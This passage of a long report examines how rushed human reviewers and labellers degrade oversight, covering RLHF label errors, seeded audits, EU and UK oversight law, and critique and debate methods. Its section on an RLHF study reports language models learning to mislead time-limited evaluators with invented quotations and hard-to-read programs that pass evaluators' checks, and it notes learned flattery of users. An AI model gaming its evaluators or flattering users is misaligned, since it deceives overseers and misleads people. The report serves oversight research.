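A new model trained on the same records will give lower scores to transactions like the 595 wrongly cleared ones, because the records usually label such transactions as harmless. Analysts will then see fewer of them. The share of alerts that analysts confirm may even rise, which would look like an improvement.

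One way to avoid this bias is to let a random group of transactions through and see which turn out to be fraudulent. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that this means accepting some losses, and it works only where fraud eventually comes to light.

Rechecking cleared alerts takes less work. In the example, about 5.6% of them are frauds, so a careful second look at 200 would find about 11. But rechecking them can't reveal fraud in transactions that never raised an alert. Only about one in 10,000 of those is fraudulent, so a random sample would have to be very large to find many frauds. U.S. Bank's abandoned tests of transactions just below the threshold were a sensible compromise, since fraud is more likely there than far below it.

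All such checks rely on the same analysts, whose time is already short. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes letting a model approve or block transactions by itself only where recent random audits show that it makes few mistakes. In simulated audits on three public datasets, the method automated 67–84% of decisions. People still had to review 24–46% of all transactions, because the audits added between 8.5 and 24 percentage points to the cases that needed a human decision anyway. Too few audits produced evidence too slowly to justify automation, while too many used up the time that automation was supposed to save.

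## How hurried labelling affects AI trained on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), workers known as labellers or raters compare answers from an AI, and developers use their choices to change how the AI behaves. These judgments are collected to train the AI, whereas a bank's model learns from its analysts' mistakes only as a side effect of their main job, which is to stop fraud. A radiologist who misses a cancer harms one patient, but if labellers keep missing the same kind of false claim, the AI may learn to make such claims to everyone who uses it.

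### How comparisons become rewards

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe three stages:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers.
2. Labellers see pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the labellers' choices.
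3. Developers train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they had after the first stage.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

P(A preferred) = σ(rA − rB)

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the gap between them into a probability. If the scores are equal, labellers should choose each answer half the time. If A scores 2.2 higher than B, they should choose A 90% of the time.

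One wrong label among tens of thousands makes almost no difference. The harm depends on how often labellers are wrong and whether their mistakes favour the same kinds of answer.

### Random errors

Suppose that a labeller records the opposite of what a careful reading would have led to with probability ε, whichever answer is better. A label in favour of A then comes either from a sound judgment for A or from a mistaken one against B's merits. If p = σ(rA − rB) is the true preference for A, the share of labels in A's favour is:

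(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)σ(rA − rB) + ε

The table applies this to a pair for which p is 90%.

| Error rate ε | Labels that favour A | Reward gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

A labeller who guesses is wrong half the time, so if labellers guessed on 40% of pairs and judged the rest correctly, 20% of their labels would be wrong.

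Random labelling errors shrink the largest gaps between reward scores the most. At an error rate of 20%, an answer that every careful labeller would reject still wins a fifth of its comparisons, so the reward model learns a gap of no more than 1.4. It still scores a dangerous answer below a good one, but by too little.

The gap determines how far training changes the AI. In theory, the third stage multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by e^((rA − rB)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying. If the AI starts out giving both answers equally often and β is 1, accurate labels lead it to give the better answer 90% of the time. With a labelling error rate of 20%, it does so 74% of the time. Developers can largely compensate by halving β.

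If errors are purely random, hurrying can make sense. When people are closely divided over a pair, the information in each label is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. Suppose that halving the time per label raises the error rate from 10% to 20%. Each label then contains 0.36 units of information instead of 0.64, but labellers produce twice as many labels, so the total is slightly higher, at 0.72. A somewhat larger rise in the error rate would reverse the result.

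In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the effect of random errors by swapping labels in a public dataset of human preferences. For a small reward model, the average reward gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped, compared with 33% for a larger model. The formula puts the halving point at about 19% for a pair with a true preference of 90%, and up to 25% for closer pairs, so it is roughly right.

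Developers often test a reward model by how often it ranks a pair of answers correctly. With 10% of the labels swapped, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The formula explains why, since random errors shrink the gap between two answers but leave the better one ahead. Wu also had reward models trained on swapped labels pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, their picks were no better than random, yet the scores they gave those picks still rose with the number of answers.

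### Errors that labellers share

Averaging over many labels doesn't remove an error that most labellers make. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that independent errors centred on a stable preference average out as a dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction remains.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that longer answers are likely to look more helpful and that people may prefer an answer that is fluent but wrong. Haste plausibly strengthens both tendencies, because a labeller can see at a glance which answer is longer or sounds more confident, but checking a date or a quotation can take minutes.

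Suppose careful labellers choose a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one 90% of the time. The table compares two hypothetical groups of hurried labellers, one that guesses and one that favours longer answers and so chooses the correct one only 30% of the time.

| Share of labels made in a hurry | Labels for the correct answer if hurried labellers guess | Labels for the correct answer if they favour length |
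|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 40% | 74% | 66% |
| 80% | 58% | 42% |
| 100% | 50% | 30% |

Hurried labellers who guess never cause the reward model to rank the wrong answer first, but hurried labellers who all prefer longer answers do once they supply more than two-thirds of the labels. Collecting more labels then only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Halving β makes the AI give the wrong answer more often. With 80% of labels made in a hurry, it would give the correct answer 42% of the time when β is 1, but only about a third of the time when β is 0.5.

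During training, the AI also produces kinds of answer that labellers never saw. Any that exploit the labellers' weakness score well, so the AI may end up writing longer or more confident answers than any in the original comparisons. Something similar seems to have happened with flattery. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, which helps to explain why chatbots agree with their users too readily.

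Hurried labellers probably make most of their mistakes on pairs that are hard to tell apart. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps preserved most of it. This experiment overstates the harm from hurried labelling, because Wu reversed the labels on all of the close pairs, while a labeller who guesses gets half of them right.

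Some evidence suggests that errors in real datasets are not just random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that labellers' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. Some verdicts would have changed by chance because fewer votes remained, and haste is only one possible reason for inconsistency.

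### Timers and pay

Companies that manage labellers monitor speed closely. According to FES's *how is data work for ai counted*, average handling time is one of the most widely used measures in data work. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes contract work in which every task had a timer, and the software reassigned the task if a worker ran out of time. Salomons had to rush despite being quick with computers, and calls time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive". This is one person's experience, but others report the same pressure.

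The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those whose tasks came with estimated completion times felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work. 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad, and the survey didn't measure accuracy, but workers are well placed to know when they are cutting corners.

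Pay can hurry labellers just as a timer can. Workers in the survey earned a median of $15 an hour, and two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, usually without pay. Where companies pay per task, working faster is the simplest way to earn more. In an example from The Nation, a $50 assignment might take 6 hours or 16, which is $8.33 or $3.13 an hour. Even British radiologists, who were far better paid than most labellers, reported CT scans about twice as fast when hospitals paid them per scan.

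In 2025, Google's contract raters, many of whom work on its Gemini chatbot through the company GlobalLogic, described growing pressure. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that hundreds of workers lost their jobs early that year, and that at least one remaining team heard its workload would increase. Moderators had to be 97% accurate while asking each other fewer questions. Google said that GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, was responsible for working conditions.

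Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that GlobalLogic first paid its most qualified raters $28–32 an hour, then hired others through contractors for $18–22. Raters already faced short deadlines when they worked on Bard, Gemini's predecessor, and sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

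Three minutes may be plenty to judge a short reply to a simple question, but it is very little for harder ones. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, just to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions.

In the same experiment, when people also marked specific passages in both answers, the average time rose by only 36 seconds, but each reading produced about ten training pairs instead of one. Most of the effort goes into reading, so a developer who needs more data may do better to collect more labels from each careful reading than to shorten the reading.

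### What happens to labels when people speed up

It is much less clear how many more mistakes labellers make when they have less time. Recorded times are hard to interpret, because a quick choice may mean that the better answer was obvious or that the labeller barely read either one. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried to use quick choices as a sign of strong preference, but the signal was weak. The paper's possible explanations include poor labels from habitually fast labellers and some people skimming the longer texts.

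A direct test would randomly give labellers either two or ten minutes to compare the same pairs, then check their choices against those of experts with no time limit. Such tests are hard to find. Existing datasets can't easily replace them because they usually lack information on workload and time spent, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note. Their theory that strain on labellers biases preference data is still a hypothesis.

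Radiologists and patent examiners make more mistakes when they have less time, and labellers probably do too. Both the number of extra mistakes and whether they lean in one direction matter a great deal. Developers can correct fairly easily for haste that only adds guesses, but not for haste that makes labellers favour confident answers.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluators under time limits. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people with experience in reading tasks judged the answers, and ten students judged the programs. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers or faulty programs.

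| Task and source of reward | Time limit | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after RLHF, although the AI's answers were hardly more often correct. The evaluators were trying at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes for the story questions before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. In the earlier formula for the hit rate, training increased τ, the time it takes to examine an answer.

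The AI's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and included more convincing invented quotations. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones.

Even before RLHF, the evaluators accepted over 40% of the wrong answers to story questions. That is understandable, because the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes more time would have prevented.

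In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast serious doubt on the experiment as a guide to ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found that the software had cut the stories so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. Roughly a third of the programming problems were also cut short. Wen and colleagues told them that limiting the reward model's information was part of the design.

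Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the AI no longer gained reward by getting worse at the task. When they kept the newer model but removed the full stories, it learned to do little more than guess. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the other two set-ups. They agree that training on human approval gives an AI some incentive to mislead people.

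The flawed version is still informative about haste, because a reward model that can't see the story resembles a labeller who has no time to open the source. An AI facing such a judge gains more from sounding right than from being right. When the full story was available, correct answers were rewarded. However, Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both the AI and the reward model, so their result doesn't show how much of the difference depends on what the judge can check.

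### Labellers who use AI

AI-suggested labels might help labellers who are short of time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested such labels with 410 people who tagged quotes from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw the AI's suggestions and others worked without them.

In the main set of discussions, people took longer when they saw AI suggestions, averaging 66 to 91 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, although part of the difference came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions were also more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the AI's.

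On subjective tasks, a label changed by an AI suggestion isn't necessarily worse, and people failed basic comprehension checks about equally often with and without suggestions. But these changes are a problem when the labels are used to test an AI. When Schroeder and colleagues scored AI models against labels that people had made with AI help, the models' apparent performance improved. People in the study weren't comparing chatbot answers, so the size of the shift may differ in RLHF.

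Some labellers have a chatbot do the whole task. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing this. One said, "I just needed a little boost". Mercor, which hires many such contractors, says it forbids the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. Reviewers treat very fast completion as a warning sign, so they could also flag honest people in jobs that reward speed.

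Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. If 5% of labellers always guessed and another 5% always picked the worse answer, the overall error rate would be 7.5% even if everyone else made no mistakes. That would weaken the reward signal without reversing it. Labels from a chatbot are probably right more often than these workers' labels, but they all share the chatbot's biases.

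### AI in place of labellers

Developers can also ask an AI which answer is better, or have it write critiques that help people decide. An AI judge doesn't tire or need to rush when the number of comparisons grows tenfold. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the AI classifier's hit rate stayed flat over a session while people's fell. Outlook Business reports that raters at GlobalLogic alleged the company was using their work to train a system that could replace them.

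AI judges' errors are rarely independent. Averaging a thousand labels from one model is like averaging a thousand from one person, and it removes little more than occasional mistakes. If the model rates long answers too highly, that bias will appear in every batch of labels.

Wu tested how firmly human and AI judges held their preferences. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices, but on some trials the page presented the rejected answer as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. In a similar test, the experimenter calmly told fifteen AI models that they had made the opposite choice, and nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. The comparison favours the models because they, unlike the people, could still see their original answer.

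When Wu hid the models' reasoning and left only their choices, some models did much worse, with DeepSeek-R1 accepting 52% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. Under open social pressure, most models gave up their original choice nearly every time. This could matter where developers show a judge the view of a user or another model, but it wouldn't matter much where the judge scores each pair once without seeing another opinion.

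People still need to check the labels when AI replaces human labellers. Wu describes a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which an AI rated other models' answers. People noticed the bug only when they inspected the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

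## How to measure whether reviewers are still checking

Employers usually see only what reviewers decide, whether those reviewers label chatbot answers, approve an agent's commands or read X-rays. Very different reviewers can have the same rejection rate, the obvious summary of those decisions. As given earlier, the rate is R = p × H + (1 − p) × F, where p is the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. All four reviewers in this invented table reject 3% of items.

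| Reviewer | Prevalence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty items accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Misses more than half the faults | 5% | 41% | 1% | 30 |
| Notices only glaring faults | 20% | 15% | 0% | 170 |
| Rejects items at random without reading them | 20% | 3% | 3% | 194 |

Checking whether the rejections were correct would expose the last reviewer, but it couldn't distinguish the first from the third, because neither ever rejects a sound item. It would show only that p × H is 3%.

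The rejection rate is more useful if the employer has a separate estimate of the share of items that are faulty. The hit rate, which is the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects, can't be higher than the rejection rate divided by the share that are faulty. If 20% of the items are faulty and a reviewer rejects 3% of all items, the hit rate is at most 15%. Without that estimate, someone has to find faults that the reviewer accepted, or plant some.

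### Planted threats at airports

A seeded test is a known faulty item placed secretly in the normal workload. Airports have the most experience with these tests, which they call threat image projection (TIP). Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system worked as follows:

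1. The airport kept libraries of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other forbidden items, and replaced at least 10% of them each year.
2. The software projected one of these images onto the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, at a random position. It aimed to do this for 2.9% of bags.
3. A screener who suspected a forbidden item pressed a button, and the software immediately revealed whether the threat was fictional.
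4. If it was, the software recorded a hit and the screener examined the bag again without the projected image. If it wasn't, staff inspected the bag further.
5. If the screener didn't press the button for a projected threat, the software recorded a miss.

A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some projected threats are much easier to spot than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues estimated it by splitting each screener's tests into two groups and measuring how closely the two scores agreed across screeners.

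About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the average hit rate was below 90%. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Multiplying the number of tests by k changes a reliability of r to:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

So if 100 tests give 0.7, 200 give 0.82 and 400 give 0.90. The formula closely matched the airport's data.

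The tests became less informative as scores improved. In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 tests per screener. By the last half-year it required 189, and more than half of the screeners had fewer than that. When nearly everyone scores above 90%, little variation remains to distinguish good screeners from better ones. Scores may have risen because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

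Reliability describes how well the tests rank people, which is different from how precisely they measure one person's hit rate. For n tests, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(H(1 − H) ÷ n)

If a screener has a hit rate of 80% on 100 seeded tests, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. A drop to 70% on the next 100 tests could still be chance. For a team of 20 with 100 tests each, the margin on the average is less than 2 points. Seeded tests can therefore show that a team is checking less carefully long before they can show which members are responsible.

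### Whether planted threats predict real ones

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 of these tests with the same screeners' TIP scores. Screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study by other researchers found a link in one dataset but not in another. This result helps confirm the link, although it comes from a single airport.

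TIP scores are better for comparing screeners, or tracking one team over time, than for estimating how many real threats a screener would catch. A screener who scores 90% might catch a smaller share of real threats. Hit rates were higher for projected threats than in the covert tests, probably because some projections look artificial. At another airport, screeners thought about a third of the projections looked unrealistic.

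The scores also leave out false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have a perfect hit rate. The airport's system counted how often screeners rejected bags without a projected threat, but many of the rejected bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. An organisation that seeds known faults should also seed items it knows to be sound, or recheck a sample of rejections.

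### When seeding changes the hit rate

Seeding adds faults to the workload, so the low-prevalence effect can distort the result. If a share s of all items are seeded faults, the prevalence that reviewers experience is:

s + (1 − s) × p

Suppose 2% of an AI system's output is faulty, and an organisation plants known faults in 8% of the workload to get test results quickly. About 10% of the items reviewers see are then faulty. If the reviewers behave like Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, who looked for pictures of tools, they will catch 81% of the faults during the test but 69% after it ends. An organisation that plants faults only during an annual audit would therefore overestimate how many its reviewers catch during the rest of the year. If 20% of the output were already faulty, the same test would raise the share of faulty items only to about 26%, which should affect the catch rate much less.

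Permanent seeding avoids this problem because reviewers always work at the higher prevalence. It may even improve their performance, which is one reason airports use it. But the benefit extends to real faults only if reviewers can't tell them from planted ones. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it contains no projected threat. They recommend adding frequent covert tests, partly to keep screeners expecting real threats.

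At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a reviewer would handle about 3,450 items to complete 100 tests. That would take about 14 working days at 240 items a day, but nearly seven months at 24 a day. If each review takes 20 minutes, the 100 tests take 33 hours of the reviewer's time.

The planted fault must also be harmless if the reviewer accepts it. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, for example, the dangerous command never ran. A software company could plant bugs it has found in the past and remove them before release. However, reviewers who catch those bugs might still miss new kinds.

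### Looking for accepted faults

In a random re-audit, someone carefully rechecks a random sample of accepted items. This quickly distinguishes the first and third reviewers in the opening table. An auditor would find no faults in 200 items accepted by the perfect reviewer, but about 35 in 200 items accepted by the reviewer who notices only glaring faults.

An audit is less conclusive when faults are rare. If the auditor finds none in 200 accepted items, up to 1.5% of all accepted items could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. A reviewer who correctly rejects 3% of items could then be catching as few as 67% of the faulty items. Auditors also miss faults, particularly if they are as rushed as the reviewers.

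In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests sampling decision logs at a set rate, such as 10%. With 240 items a day, that is 24 items, or eight hours of auditing at 20 minutes each. A fixed percentage therefore takes more of auditors' time as volume grows, although the precision of an audit depends mainly on how many items it covers. A few hundred items a month may be enough whether the organisation makes 5,000 decisions in that time or 50,000.

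A second, independent review makes it possible to estimate the hit rate without an auditor who knows the right answers. Suppose two people review the same items without seeing each other's decisions. Reviewer A finds 40 faults, reviewer B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same faults. A caught 30 of the 50 faults that B found, so A's hit rate is about 60%. If A's 40 faults are about 60% of the total, there are roughly 67 faults, including about 7 that both reviewers missed.

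Estimating reviewer A's hit rate from the faults reviewer B catches works only if those faults are no easier for A than the others. If the items also contain 33 subtle faults that neither reviewer can see, A's true hit rate is 40%. Reviewers who have both seen the same AI verdict are especially likely to miss the same faults. Agreement between two reviewers is an even worse guide, because two people who approve everything always agree.

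Some faults that reviewers miss come to light without an audit, as when a cardholder reports fraud or a woman develops cancer between screenings. An organisation can estimate its reviewers' hit rate by dividing the faults they caught by the total of those caught and those discovered later. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100 faults and only half of the other 20 surface, this method overstates the hit rate as 89% instead of 80%. Missed faults can also take years to surface, and in money laundering they often never do.

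### Signs of weak review in the records

Review logs are cheaper than audits but provide only indirect evidence. The average time per item is a weak measure of scrutiny because it depends on the mix of items. In PRAIM, for example, radiologists typically spent about six times as long on scans with an alert as on those tagged normal.

Checking whether reviewers still spend longer on harder items is more informative than looking at review time alone. A programmer who approves a ten-line change in 40 seconds may have read it properly, but one who approves 500 lines in the same time has not. The comparison requires a measure of difficulty, and length is only a rough one. Recorded times also include interruptions, and if managers set a minimum time, reviewers can meet it by leaving the item open while they do something else.

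Records of what reviewers opened can show that they skipped a check, but not that they did one. A doctor who rejects an insurance claim without opening the patient's file hasn't checked the claim, but opening the file doesn't prove that the doctor read it. Comments that identify a specific problem are better evidence of scrutiny. However, reviewers comment less when the work improves, so a drop in comments doesn't necessarily mean they are checking less. If managers reward comments, reviewers can also write trivial ones or have an AI write them.

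Like the rejection rate, the rate at which reviewers agree with an AI doesn't show whether they overrule it in the right cases. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrules it 50 times. If the AI was correct in 30 of the cases the reviewer overruled, the reviewer caught only 20 of its 50 mistakes, despite overruling it as often as it was wrong.

A better measure is how often reviewers agree with AI verdicts that are known to be wrong. An organisation can use mistakes that came to light later, though these are probably easier to notice than the rest, or it can plant wrong verdicts. The test should also include correct verdicts, because a reviewer who always rejected the AI's suggestions would score perfectly on a test that contained only wrong ones. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data-protection authority CNIL, warns that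 some people reject an AI's suggestions on principle, while others accept them blindly.

Separating automation bias from lack of skill also requires having reviewers judge similar cases without the AI. The British mammogram readers who caught 39% of the cancers their software had missed could catch 71%. The EDPS checklist recommends periodic tests of this kind. Spatola argues for testing people after they have used a system repeatedly. He describes research in which people who had come to rely on an AI's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors. A test during initial training could miss that decline.

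### What the AI Act requires

European and British rules on human oversight focus much more on what reviewers must be able and authorised to do than on how often they succeed. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to detect anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and override or disregard them. Article 14, which contains these requirements, doesn't set a minimum hit rate or require anyone to measure one.

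Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. All of the Act's rules were due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for high-risk systems:

- They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
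- Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A company that installs recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 14. The European Commission could still recommend measuring reviewers' performance, because the Act provides for guidelines on these requirements. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (May 2026) described these guidelines as still to come and said that such guidelines are not binding.

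### Meaningful human involvement in data-protection law

Data-protection law restricts significant decisions about people that are "based solely" on automated processing. A decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, according to 2018 European guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD).

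Britain has put a similar test into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, explains what this means in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should:

- review the decision before it takes effect, at a point where the review can change the outcome
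- have the authority and discretion to alter it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- consider the relevant data behind the decision.

The ICO says its criteria for human involvement apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and that organisations should record how the person was involved. This gives organisations an incentive to glance at every decision rather than review some of them properly. An organisation that properly reviews a tenth of its decisions has to treat the rest as solely automated and apply extra safeguards, while one that glances at all of them can claim human involvement throughout. A glance shouldn't meet the ICO's criteria, but it would be hard to prove that reviewers had only glanced without a measured hit rate or a detailed log.

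According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition avoids flagging careful reviewers who routinely agree because the AI is nearly always right.

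The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, comes closer to measuring whether reviewers are checking. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers manageable caseloads and to log when and why they overrule the AI. It also suggests "mystery shopping" as an optional measure, in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

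The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that British organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The rules may become firmer, because the ICO must produce a statutory code of practice on AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects courts will have to take the code into account (*The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

The EDPS checklist goes furthest, suggesting that institutions track the error detection rate, which is essentially the hit rate, and regularly insert anomalies to measure how accurately and quickly people respond. It also recommends a maximum workload per shift. But it is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS says it is not a formal compliance test.

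None of these laws or guidance documents requires organisations to measure how many faults their reviewers catch. The paper *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that EU law should include continuous, rigorous assessment of how well human control works.

EU aviation security rules, reproduced by Eurlexa (2024), already require an evaluation of each X-ray screener's performance every six months. They also require threat image projection (TIP) systems, which insert fictional threats into the X-ray images, to store each screener's responses for at least a year. Buser and colleagues add that screeners whose TIP scores fall below a threshold must have extra training.

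A similar rule would be harder to write for recruitment or welfare benefits, where experts may disagree about which decisions are wrong. But employers and benefits offices could still plant clear-cut errors, such as an assessment based on another applicant's records, and count how many their reviewers catch.

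## What limited human attention means for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI whose output is too large or too difficult to check unaided. Size and difficulty are separate problems, and Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the term "amplified oversight" for the problem of difficulty because "scalable" could mean either. Most of the research is about difficulty. A typical experiment gives someone a hard question and measures whether AI help leads to a better answer, but an organisation with 240 items a day also needs to know how long each answer takes.

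In the earlier formula for the hit rate, a method can save time in two ways, which look the same on a timesheet. It can reduce τ, the time an item takes to examine, so that a shorter review catches as many faults as before. Or it can reduce only t, the time the reviewer spends, and the hit rate then falls unless the AI catches the faults the reviewer no longer looks for.

The main designs use people's time differently:

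| Design | What the AI does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques | Lists possible faults in an item | Checks each one, and looks for faults that aren't listed |
| Debate | Argues for opposite answers, with one AI on each side | Reads the arguments and picks a winner |
| Task splitting | Divides a question into smaller ones and answers the easier ones | Answers the rest |
| Escalation | Reviews every item and decides the clear cases | Reviews the unclear cases |

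*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate with two methods that train AI models to do some of the judging, and concludes that it is too early to rank the three for agents in everyday use.

### Critiques

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, then ranked several critiques of it (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell which critiques had found them.

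CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers OpenAI paid to review the code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. Programmers who started from its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. OpenAI says a second person preferred these joint reviews to an unassisted programmer's more than 60% of the time.

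The programmers took a median of about 50 minutes per review, which would allow fewer than ten reviews in an eight-hour day. The aim was to make reviews more thorough, not faster. Every program in the main tests contained a known bug. If most programs had no bugs, reviewers would see many more invented bugs for each real one and might start to dismiss both, as airport screeners did with unreliable alarms.

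Critiques could still save time, though much more in confirming faults than in ruling out others. CriticGPT commented on an average of four passages per answer. If each comment takes two minutes to check, a reviewer can deal with all four in eight minutes. Stopping there is sensible only if the critic misses very little, because the reviewer won't catch any fault it missed. A reviewer who goes on to search the rest of the code may need nearly as long as before.

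### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Their hope was that a judge could settle a question that would be too hard to answer directly, because each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge would need to read in an ideal case:

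1. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation that supports her answer.
2. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If Alice's answer is wrong, she must have made a mistake somewhere, and Bob can point to it. If all her steps are right, the judge will find nothing wrong with whichever one Bob picks. For a calculation with s simple steps, the judge has to read at most

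log₂(s) + 3

bits of information. The first part identifies the disputed step, and the other three bits are the step's result and its two inputs. A million steps would require about 23 bits, and two million would require 24.

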